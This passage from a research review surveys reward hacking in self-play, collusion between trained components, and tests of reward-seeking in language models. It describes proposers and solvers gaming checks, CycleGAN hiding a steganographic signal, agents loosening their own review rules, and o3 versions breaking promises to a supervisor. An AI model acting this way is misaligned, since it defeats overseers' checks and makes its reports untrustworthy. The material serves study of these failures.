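Neither adversary depended on a flaw in the scoring. KataGo had trained under the same rules and could have avoided the early loss by playing on. Most amateurs can beat the adversaries, yet the adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so non-transitive cycles persist even when one player is superhuman. The ring attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out.

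Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences and trained adversaries against each one. The table gives results for ring attacks:

| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice from ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 65% | 4,096 |
| More of the same practice (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
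| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo's developers had begun giving it extra practice against the attack by starting a small share of self-play games from positions typical of it. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but retrained adversaries beat them with variants of the attack. One exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games at 512 steps of search. With more search, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 steps, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study from FAR.AI.

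The nine-round defence trained two learners in turn, a defender and an adversary. In each round, the defender played some of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender. With enough search, each new defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so the two didn't simply cycle. It helped that the training data still included games from every round. But the final defender wasn't robust to new variants. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary with less than 5% of the final defender's computation, and it won 81% of games at 512 steps, though only 4% at 4,096.

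The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, because a policy has little incentive to explore when its opponent is equally strong and chooses moves the same way. If both sides misjudge a kind of position, neither learns to steer the game toward it.

A separately trained adversary found, with a modest amount of computation, a weakness that one network playing both sides had missed. But adding such an adversary to the training didn't remove the weakness, so a second learner isn't enough unless it produces a wide enough range of attacks. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, since it took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

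*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44%. This is encouraging, but Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, so an adversary trained specifically against the new network would be a harder test.

### Tasks without a right answer

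*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model to write and answer questions that require searching a copy of Wikipedia. As the proposer, the model receives an answer, looks up related facts and writes a question that should lead to it. As the solver, it tries to answer that question. The solver's reward is the share of its attempts that reach the answer, and the proposer's reward is the share that fail, so the game is zero-sum, like Go. But unlike a Go player, who can't change the rules during a game, the proposer can win every round by writing a question that doesn't lead to the answer.

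To prevent this, Lu and colleagues give the solver the documents that the proposer found and discard any question it can't answer from them. Ambiguous questions can still pass this check. For example, the proposer could retrieve five biographies and generate the question "Who was born earliest?" The question has a clear answer within those five documents, but not for a solver searching the whole encyclopedia, because it doesn't specify which five people to compare. Lu and colleagues therefore add unrelated documents to the check, so that a question has to identify its answer among more candidates.

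Without the check, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 49.5 out of 100 on general questions and 36.7 on questions that combine several facts. With the check and four unrelated documents, it averaged 60.0 and 41.6. With seven unrelated documents, its average on the questions that combine several facts fell to 35.9. Lu and colleagues attribute this drop to confusion during the check.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of such a filter from that of the rewards. In its coding task, the proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model plays both roles. The filter runs each program twice and admits it to the training pool only if it runs without error and gives the same output both times. Without the filter, every proposal in a readable format enters the pool.

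They also varied what each role's reward was based on. They scored the solver either against the program's true output or by agreement, meaning the share of its 16 answers to the same task that match. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

Python has complications that could cause a collapse by themselves. The output of some programs varies between runs, and the model has seen a great deal of Python before. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, where every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations in each language:

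| Proposer scored against | Solver scored by | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before self-play) | (before self-play) | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
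| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards. A solver scored by agreement can collect the full reward by giving the same answer 16 times, right or wrong. Without the filter, such solvers reached nearly perfect agreement and nearly zero accuracy within about 200 steps. Solvers scored against the true output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, so the true output was no longer a meaningful target.

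The results in the artificial language, which has no ambiguous programs, support this explanation. The solvers scored against the true output stayed near their starting accuracy even without the filter. Only the solvers scored by agreement collapsed. The gains with the filter are less certain, because the test had 150 questions and sampling error alone is about 4 percentage points.

Agreement works as a reward as long as the solver's mistakes are more scattered than its correct answers. Suppose 7 of the solver's 16 answers are correct and the other 9 are all different. Each correct answer then earns 7/16, or 0.44, while each wrong one earns 1/16, or 0.06, so training favours the correct answer. If a program has no definite output, there is no correct answer to agree on, and training rewards whichever answer is most common.

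Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more for stability than the choice of reward. Their results support this for Python, but the filter also supplied outside information, because it ran every program and excluded those without a stable result, even when neither role's reward used the true output. The filter's success therefore doesn't show that a model can improve without outside information.

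Two of the runs scored the solver by agreement and had no filter. Surprisingly, in Python, the run whose proposer was scored against the true output collapsed faster than the run whose proposer was scored against its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that access to the truth leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver can most easily learn to agree on such programs.

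This explanation needs more evidence. When the same proposer reward was paired with a solver scored against the true output, the pool filled with ambiguous programs rather than clean ones. In the artificial language, the proposer with access to the truth also led to higher final accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18. Still, the result shows that putting accurate information into one role's reward doesn't necessarily protect the other role.

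Pu and colleagues then let some failed programs through the filter, in the configuration where neither role's reward depended on the true output. Admitting 5% of the failed programs widened the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with 20% admitted, but dropped to 0.004 with 40%. An average over a wider set of tests still looked normal at 40%, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

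In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450 the run's accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the run with a strict filter. Strangely, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start. Chance differences between runs may be large, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

### Valid tasks that teach nothing

Even a perfect validity filter doesn't measure whether a task is worth solving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this problem in theorem proving, where the Lean proof checker reliably checks every proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. For each unproved target, a proposer wrote a related, easier theorem for the solver to practise on. The Guide, a separate frozen copy of the starting model, rated each practice theorem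 on its relevance and how clearly it was stated. The proposer's reward was the Guide's rating multiplied by a difficulty reward.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer began writing long, convoluted theorems. Eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove more of these theorems than of the Guide-approved ones, which gave it more training data, but it proved fewer of the targets. The proposer had exploited a scoring rule that rewarded difficulty regardless of usefulness.

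Removing the Guide modestly lowered the share of targets the solver would eventually prove, from 67.1% to 65.5%, according to curves fitted to the results. These fitted limits vary by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unproved targets mattered more. A proposer that never saw them, and had no Guide, helped no more than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

The Guide is also a frozen judge, and the proposer is trained to raise its scores, so the proposer might find its errors too in a long enough run. Throughout the main run, the Guide's ratings stayed high and the practice theorems stayed similar to the targets. But Bailey and colleagues had first watched a long trial run, noted the flaws in the generated theorems and instructed the Guide to rate them lower. They expect harder targets to require a Guide that learns.

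The gradient-matching reward in *CompassPlay* targets usefulness directly. In the coding experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 58.4% on coding benchmarks and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% when trained with the difficulty reward. A single run with no proposer reward reached 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward gave no apparent benefit there.

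In theorem proving, the same idea at first led to copying. The proposer started from a theorem the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that theorem's proof. The easiest way to match the gradient was to resubmit the theorem with the names changed. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. *CompassPlay* stopped this by multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, which falls to zero when the new theorem uses the same words as the old one. The copying rate then stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onward.

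Averaged over the run, rewarding the proposer only for novelty led to about 8 fewer proved targets than the difficulty reward, while the combined reward led to about 14 more. After 150 iterations, the run with the combined reward had proved 2,031 targets and the run with the difficulty reward 2,010. That lead is small given that each reward was tested in only one run, although the combined reward reached the difficulty reward's final total with 40% less computing time. In the coding experiments, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it could not copy them. Hiding what a score depends on may therefore prevent an exploit that would otherwise need a penalty.

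*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a validity check with the proposer's reward. The proposer gets no reward for a task that fails the check, and the most reward for a task that passes and that the solver gets right half the time. As part of the check, the solver's most common answer must match the proposer's. This catches many broken tasks, but it can't catch errors that both roles share, which are likely when both start from similar models.

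### Chasing a moving target

Proposers can also fail when every task is valid and useful, because the solver's learning changes which tasks are the right difficulty. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, prove this for a simple model. A solver of ability φ succeeds on a question of difficulty τ with probability

σ(φ − τ)

where σ is the same squeezing function as in the reward model's loss. The proposer is rewarded for questions with a success rate close to one half, so its best choice is τ = φ.

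Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.2, which is slightly too hard. The proposer lowers the difficulty to 0.1, and then the solver's ability rises to 0.5:

| Solver's ability | Success rate at the old difficulty, 0.2 | Success rate at the new difficulty, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before learning) | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 (after learning) | 57.4% | 59.9% |

The proposer's change brings the success rate closer to 50% for the old solver but moves it further from 50% for the new one. Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the questions are slightly too hard, the solver improves by more than the gap between its old success rate and 50%, and the proposer's step is small. It also happens if the questions are too easy and the solver gets worse by more than that gap.

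The theorem covers only these cases. If the questions are too easy, making them harder is the right change both before and after the solver improves. Fan and colleagues write that large learning rates aren't the cause, but the condition depends on the size of the solver's step relative to the gap, so smaller steps make reversals rarer. The solver in this model also improves by the same amount whatever questions it gets, so the proposer has no effect on how much the solver learns. The model therefore explains why the solver's progress makes the proposer's updates go stale, but it doesn't prove that a real training loop would cycle.

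Fan and colleagues reproduced R-Zero, a method that alternates between training a proposer against a frozen solver and training a new solver on the proposer's questions. They then tested solvers from different rounds on questions from different rounds. The difficulty of the questions went up and down, although later proposers should have written harder ones. The fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. Solvers averaged 0.443 accuracy on questions from their matching rounds, with no trend toward the intended 0.5.

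The oscillation fits the theorem, but a few rounds of one method can't rule out chance. The shortfall from 0.5 could also come from a difference in labels. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct, while Fan and colleagues measured accuracy using labels from DeepSeek-3.2. A proposer could therefore hit its target exactly under R-Zero's labels and still miss it under the DeepSeek-3.2 labels.

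Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, instead attribute R-Zero's early plateau to the model reinforcing its own errors and to its questions becoming less varied. Their version shows the proposer a few human-written examples, trains the solver partly on human data and selects questions of medium difficulty. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 49.9 across nine benchmarks before training, 53.7 with R-Zero and 56.7 with this version, which used 5% of a human-labelled dataset. Its proposer still trained against a changing solver, so that alone doesn't prevent progress.

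The solver's learning can also leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. In one of Bailey and colleagues' experiments, a common reinforcement learning objective made the solver give almost the same answer on every attempt, so it solved most tasks either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward for either kind of task, so it stopped improving, and the solver ended up proving about as many targets as it had without a proposer.

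Freezing the proposer gives the solver an opponent that doesn't change, but the solver ends up weaker than when both learn. In *Search Self-play*, a solver trained against a frozen proposer soon succeeded on about 90% of the proposer's questions and then began to overfit. It averaged 44.2 on the benchmarks, compared with 41.5 before training and 49.5 when both roles learned. Bailey and colleagues' solver also ran out of useful practice theorems when the proposer was frozen, and it did worse than when the proposer kept learning without a Guide.

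DARC freezes its proposer too, but first trains it to write questions at whatever difficulty the designers request. It measures difficulty with a fixed solver, so the scale stays the same throughout training. The new solver then works through the questions from easy to hard. Across three base models and nine benchmarks, this raised the average score by 10.9 points, more than R-Zero did. The gain can't be credited to the fixed difficulty scale alone, because DARC also bases its questions on documents and gets its answer labels from a copy of the solver that can read those documents. A much stronger solver could still run out of questions to learn from, since the hardest ones are those that the fixed solver almost never answers correctly.

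## Experiments on collusion between components

In most of the self-play experiments, the proposer gained when the solver failed, so the two had little to cooperate on. When two components' objectives don't conflict, they may be able to collude. An experiment can identify collusion by establishing three things:

1. Both components' training scores rise.
2. The true objective does not improve.
3. The gain disappears when the experimenter trains the components apart, either by freezing one or by giving each a partner from another run.

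The third condition excludes ordinary exploitation, which works on a frozen judge too.

Components can collude only if their objectives are not opposed. A GAN doesn't meet this condition, because its discriminator is penalised for classifying a generated image as real. The components also need a channel, meaning an output of one that the other receives. Finally, training has to coordinate their behaviour, which is easier when they share weights or when the gradient to one component passes through the other.

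### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose two networks mark the same answers right or wrong, and each earns 1 whenever their marks match. Half of the answers are right. A network that checks honestly marks 90% of answers correctly, and the two make their mistakes independently. Either network can instead approve everything. In this invented example, both networks always get the same average score:

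| | Second network checks | Second network approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| First network checks | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| First network approves everything | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Two honest checkers agree with probability 0.82, since both are correct (0.9 × 0.9) or both are mistaken (0.1 × 0.1). Neither gains by switching to approval on its own, because a checker and an approver agree only half the time. Mutual approval is stable for the same reason and earns a higher reward, but it lowers the share of correct marks from 90% to 50%. A network trained beside a partner frozen at honest checking would learn to check, so mutual approval meets all three conditions for collusion.

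Once one network approves everything more than 39% of the time, approving everything becomes the better choice for the other. Mutual approval remains stable unless the program scores at least about 56% of marks against the correct answer instead of the partner's mark.

Agents can also approve each other's work without coordinating. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of language-model agents, running on the same weights, that reviewed each other's work over ten episodes. The rules allowed an agent to accept work only after receiving its partner's complete log, but a message limit kept the log from arriving. After each episode, the agents learned whether their verdicts had been correct. The work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3, whatever the partner did. The weights stayed fixed, but the agents kept notes between episodes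 and soon wrote themselves looser versions of the rule. Both agents accepted in 65.0% of episodes.

Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but it fails the third condition, because an ordinary agent behaved as before when paired with one trained to insist on the log. The problem was how the agents were scored. The researchers' training method gave −1 for accepting without the log, 0 for rejecting without it, and +1 for a correct verdict after receiving it. Mutual acceptance fell to 1.0% of episodes, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks.

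### Hidden signals in CycleGAN

The clearest case of collusion comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs. One generator turns aerial photographs into maps, and another does the reverse. Each kind of image has its own discriminator. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the two generators as sharing a single loss, which includes a penalty for any difference between an image and its copy after a round trip through both. It gives the discriminators a separate loss without this penalty.

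The round trip is meant to keep translations faithful, since an unrelated map wouldn't help reconstruct the photograph. But a perfect round trip should be impossible, because many photographs fit the same map, differing only in details it doesn't show, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. It reconstructed details of the photographs that seemed to be missing from the maps it generated. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed plain grey there, yet the second generator, which turns maps back into photographs, restored the dots exactly. Amplifying the contrast of generated maps revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

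They ran several tests of this pattern:

- **Noise.** Random changes of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the reconstruction almost as much as any larger amount of noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied slowly across the image, did little harm.
- **Edited photographs.** They added a tree to a field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map made the second generator draw both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree.
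- **Forged maps.** By adjusting a map's pixels with gradient descent, they could make the second generator produce almost any photograph they chose, while the map still looked the same. The adjustment this required became smaller as CycleGAN trained.

The last result is the best evidence of joint behaviour, because the first generator was learning to write the signal while the second was becoming more sensitive to it. Chu and colleagues describe the second generator as "cooperating". The gradient of the round-trip penalty passes through the second generator into the first, so training adjusts the first to make faint changes that improve the reconstruction.

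The discriminators scored only how real a map looked, not how well the round trip worked, and the signal was too faint to make the map look fake. Real maps lack this pattern, so an ideal discriminator could have learned to detect it. Chu and colleagues didn't test why their discriminators failed to prevent it. The discriminators may have missed the pattern, or the generators may have gained more from the round trip than they lost by making slightly less realistic maps. The second explanation is plausible because the standard settings weight the round-trip penalty ten times as heavily as the realism term.

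The noise test blocks the channel, but the generators are still trained together. A more direct test of the third condition would pair the first generator with a second generator from another run. If the signal is a private code, the second generator should fail to decode it.

The two generators minimize the same loss, so the gradient-field test counts them as a single optimizer. Collusion can therefore occur within one optimizer, but it requires two roles, one of which the designers were relying on to check the other. Here the loss rewarded both generators for passing the check.

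Later researchers blocked the channel by blurring, compressing or adding noise to the generated image before converting it back. Wu and colleagues instead gave the information an explicit, separate route inside the network. Their training maps included place names, which aerial photographs can't show, and ordinary CycleGAN put made-up names on the maps it generated. Their version uses the separate route for anything that has no counterpart in a photograph, and adds noise to the pixels so that they can't carry hidden information. The typical pixel error on maps without names fell from 27.0 to 22.5.

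### PAIRED, a deliberate alliance

Some designers make two components allies on purpose. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a network that would build useful training mazes for an agent. A maze designer whose only aim is to make the agent fail will build mazes with no way through. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which tries the same mazes as the first, the protagonist. The designer's reward is

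regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

Both agents score 0 on an impossible maze, so its regret is 0. The designer earns reward only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet.

The antagonist and the designer both gain from higher regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that if these two jointly make their best response to the protagonist, and all three are at a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The proof treats the designer and antagonist as one player in a zero-sum game. If they don't coordinate, the equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, so the protagonist can still perform poorly if the antagonist does.

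In tests on unfamiliar mazes, PAIRED's protagonist solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials. An agent trained against a purely hostile designer solved it in 10%, and one trained on random mazes never did. Two variants of PAIRED in which the antagonist's role passed between agents did worse than the original. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of coordination, but the variants also changed how the program estimated regret.

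In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the alliance between designer and antagonist could stop helping the protagonist learn. In a car-racing simulation, the designer first found tracks on which the protagonist did badly, and the protagonist never recovered. The designer then made simpler tracks, because even those kept the antagonist ahead. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive around tracks that the antagonist drove easily.

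This looks like collusion, since the allies kept a high regret while the protagonist learned nothing useful. But the tracks were so simple that any competent driver would probably have beaten the protagonist on them. If so, replacing the antagonist would leave the gap in place, and the third condition would fail. Mediratta and colleagues blame poor exploration, and their remedies fit that diagnosis. They rewarded all three networks for varied behaviour and trained the protagonist partly to copy the antagonist. The table shows how this affected a maze task, averaged over 12 test mazes:

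| Training method | Share of trials solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with copying | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with a bonus for variety | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with both | 0.59 |
| Selecting hard mazes from random ones, with no learned designer | 0.64 |

Even with both remedies, the learned designer did no better than a method without one, though the best version of PAIRED did beat that method on the racing task.

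### One network voting on its own answers

A language model can also produce its own training signal. In self-rewarding language models, the model rates its own answers and trains on the ratings. Majority voting is a simpler method that needs no ratings and resembles the agreement reward in the self-play experiments.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. On two of the three training sets, training on this reward worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On the third and hardest, with 17,398 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer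 to almost every problem.

Other collapses leave more of the reasoning intact. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It earned the full reward because it gave 0 on every attempt. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a model trained by majority vote on mathematics scored about the same on coding and general knowledge before and after its collapse, which suggests the damage was mostly in the final answer.

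By the gradient-field test, majority-vote training has one optimizer, and no second component with which it could collude. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right one with probability 0.35 and another wrong one with probability 0.25. With enough votes, the first answer always wins, so each gradient step raises its probability. Each step therefore follows the gradient of a single function, the probability of the model's most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that majority-vote training drives the model's most likely answer toward certainty, whether or not it is correct.

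Shafayat and colleagues also ran an approximate test of separate training, in which they collected the votes from the original model in advance and trained against those fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best achieved with live voting. The collapse thus depended on the policy being able to change the votes. Using only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably. They suggest that on hard problems, a model can learn to be consistent more easily than to be right.

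### Proposer, solver and judge on shared weights

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, gave one 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three roles. The proposer writes questions, the solver answers them, and the judge scores both the questions and the answers without seeing a correct solution. The rewards are:

- **Proposer:** equal parts the judge's rating of the question, its difficulty for the solver, and correct formatting.
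- **Solver:** half the judge's score for the answer and half correct formatting.
- **Judge:** correct formatting only.

The program applies all three updates to the same weights. It also discards any question that the judge rates below 0.7 out of 1.

The judge is not rewarded for giving high scores, even though the setup looks designed for mutual approval. The solver's update also treats the judge's score as a constant, so no gradient passes through the score to make the judge more lenient. This is an important difference from CycleGAN. The judge can still become more lenient as a side effect, because every update to the solver also changes the judge's weights.

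Average accuracy over 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 59.9 in the best version, and training stayed stable for more than 250 steps. A separate language model marked most of the benchmarks against correct answers, so a lenient judge couldn't have produced the gain directly. On this evidence, the roles did not collude, at least over a run of that length.

Chen and colleagues then switched off training for one role at a time. The average score fell by 2.1 points without solver training, 2.0 without proposer training and 2.6 without judge training. Even without solver training, the model scored 2.5 points above its starting level, so practice in the other roles apparently improved its answers. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, which the model practised in all three roles and which the evaluation needed to find an answer. Removing the filter on questions lowered the average by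 3.7 points, more than switching off training for any one role.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* also credits shared weights with helping both of its roles. Its solver sees only a written description of each problem, and an outside optimization program determines the right answer, so the two roles can't earn rewards just by agreeing with each other.

Sharing weights also has drawbacks. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) warns that agreement between the roles is an unreliable check because they share errors. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* found that a shared model's outputs lost variety faster when both roles trained than when the proposer was frozen, probably because the weights received twice as many updates.

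Separate networks can improve together as well. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a proposer and a solver that began as two copies of the same model. The solver earns 1 for matching the proposer's answer. With that reward alone, the two could agree on easy or wrong answers, so the proposer earns 1.1 minus the solver's success rate, plus a small bonus for variety, and gets nothing if the success rate is 20% or less. Before the bonus, full agreement gives the proposer 0.1, while a success rate of 25% gives it 0.85. The proposer also works from passages of mathematical text, which helps to keep its answers correct. After initial fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 41.5 on six mathematics benchmarks, and training with the proposer raised this to 51.2.

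### Telling collusion from self-agreement

If a judge's scores rose without a gain in accuracy, one could find the cause by repeating the run in three ways: with shared weights, with a separate judge that keeps learning, and with a separate frozen judge. All three runs should start from the same model and use the same rewards.

| Where the score rises without accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
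| In all three runs | The policy exploits the judge without its help |
| With a learning judge, shared or separate, but not with a frozen one | The policy and judge adapt to each other, which is collusion |
| Only with shared weights | Updates for one role change the other, so one network is satisfying itself |

Shafayat and colleagues compared the first and last of these runs for majority voting, but didn't include the middle one, in which two separately trained copies would vote on each other's answers. Chen and colleagues kept the three roles on one set of weights in all their comparisons, so they can't separate the benefits of having several roles from those of sharing weights.

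A second test would score each policy's answers with a judge from a different run. Answers that rely on a private code like CycleGAN's should no longer score well, while answers that exploit a common weakness still should. The new judge should start from a different base model, because two judges from the same base model may share the weakness.

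## Evidence from trained models and production training runs

When training ends, designers usually remove the judge and release the policy, which may end the conflict between the two. A policy can exploit a judge without representing it, because gradient steps strengthen whatever behavior scored well. But a policy could also learn to work out what its judge rewards and make that its aim. It would then keep the aim after the judge was gone, and might behave differently whenever it expected nobody to score it.

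### The argument over maximizing a grade

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building any agent whose aim is a high evaluation. Suppose designers who want diamonds build a judge that predicts how many diamonds a plan would yield, and an actor that proposes plans and cares only about the judge's prediction. Some possible plans would get an enormous prediction by exploiting the judge's errors, and the actor would rank those plans best. An actor trained as intended would therefore look for the judge's errors. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a judge secure against an equally capable actor, and about 90% confident even if the judge was reasonably smarter.

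Turner compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing things their mother would rate as hard work. The second child gains from deceiving the mother. The first may misjudge what hard work is, but has no reason to look for flaws in anyone's judgement.

Turner separately claimed that a trained model need not pursue reward. In methods such as PPO, reward determines which computations the gradient steps strengthen. The network may never represent the reward, let alone pursue it. Scoring a policy during training therefore does not necessarily produce an agent that seeks high scores, and Turner's first argument applies only to agents that do.

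Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that putting a value directly into an agent carries a similar risk. He argued that every method takes information about what is good from people and uses it to select strongly among plans, so an error at any stage can grow. If designers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them even once, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them with all its ability. A child meant to value hard work might instead value difficulty, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. A judge only has to be robust enough that the particular actor it evaluates can't exploit its remaining errors. Shah objected that Turner had described how one approach fails without comparing it with how the other fails.

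Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Turner was really objecting to simple judges that nobody updates and that face an unlimited range of plans. Byrnes also argued that the conflict doesn't disappear when the AI holds the value itself. The AI and the programmer may have different ideas of what a diamond is, so what the AI treats as an ingenious way to make diamonds may look to the programmer like an exploit. The conflict is then between the AI and the programmer, who is easy to forget because the diagram of the system leaves them out.

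Turner answered that an agent with imperfect values at least isn't searching for inputs that exploit the imperfections. This holds when the agent would recognise the error as an error, as with a plan that yields fewer diamonds than it predicted. It doesn't help in Shah's case, because an agent that values pictures of diamonds has made no mistake by its own standards. After talking with Byrnes, Turner narrowed the argument to agents whose main or only goal is the judge's output, which excludes a person who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun.

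Researchers can create a model with something like this aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one for auditors to practice on, which exploits the systematic biases of RLHF reward models and conceals that objective. This does not establish whether training produces such an aim when nobody intends it.

### A test on four versions of o3

A model that seeks its judge's approval acts the same as one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the judge rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its judge. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the judge rewards. The logic is close to Kenton and colleagues' test for agency.

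Stating the judge's preference in the prompt is unreliable, since a capable model may treat the statement as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on documents written by another language model, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, set in a world where a given claim about the judge's preference was true. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what the judge rewards but never how an AI behaves, so a model couldn't pick up the behaviour by copying it.

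A single claim gave ambiguous results. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model that learned of the judge's preference might likewise infer that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the judge prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

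gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

A positive gap means the model sided with the judge. The four parties were the judge, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. They form six pairs, so with three coding-style issues and two directions for each, every version of the model needed 36 fine-tuned copies.

The versions came from four points in one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the judge's favour rose from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party opposed the judge. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises.

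Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. One set of documents described a judge that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed the roles. In the evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with about 300 attempts behind each figure:

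| Version of o3 | Judge rewards completion | Judge rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Before it had seen any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the judge rewarded completion changed little. Nearly all of the gap comes from the drop in broken promises when it learned that the judge rewarded honesty. The late version could therefore keep its promises, but mostly did so when it had learned that honesty would score well. A second evaluation, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

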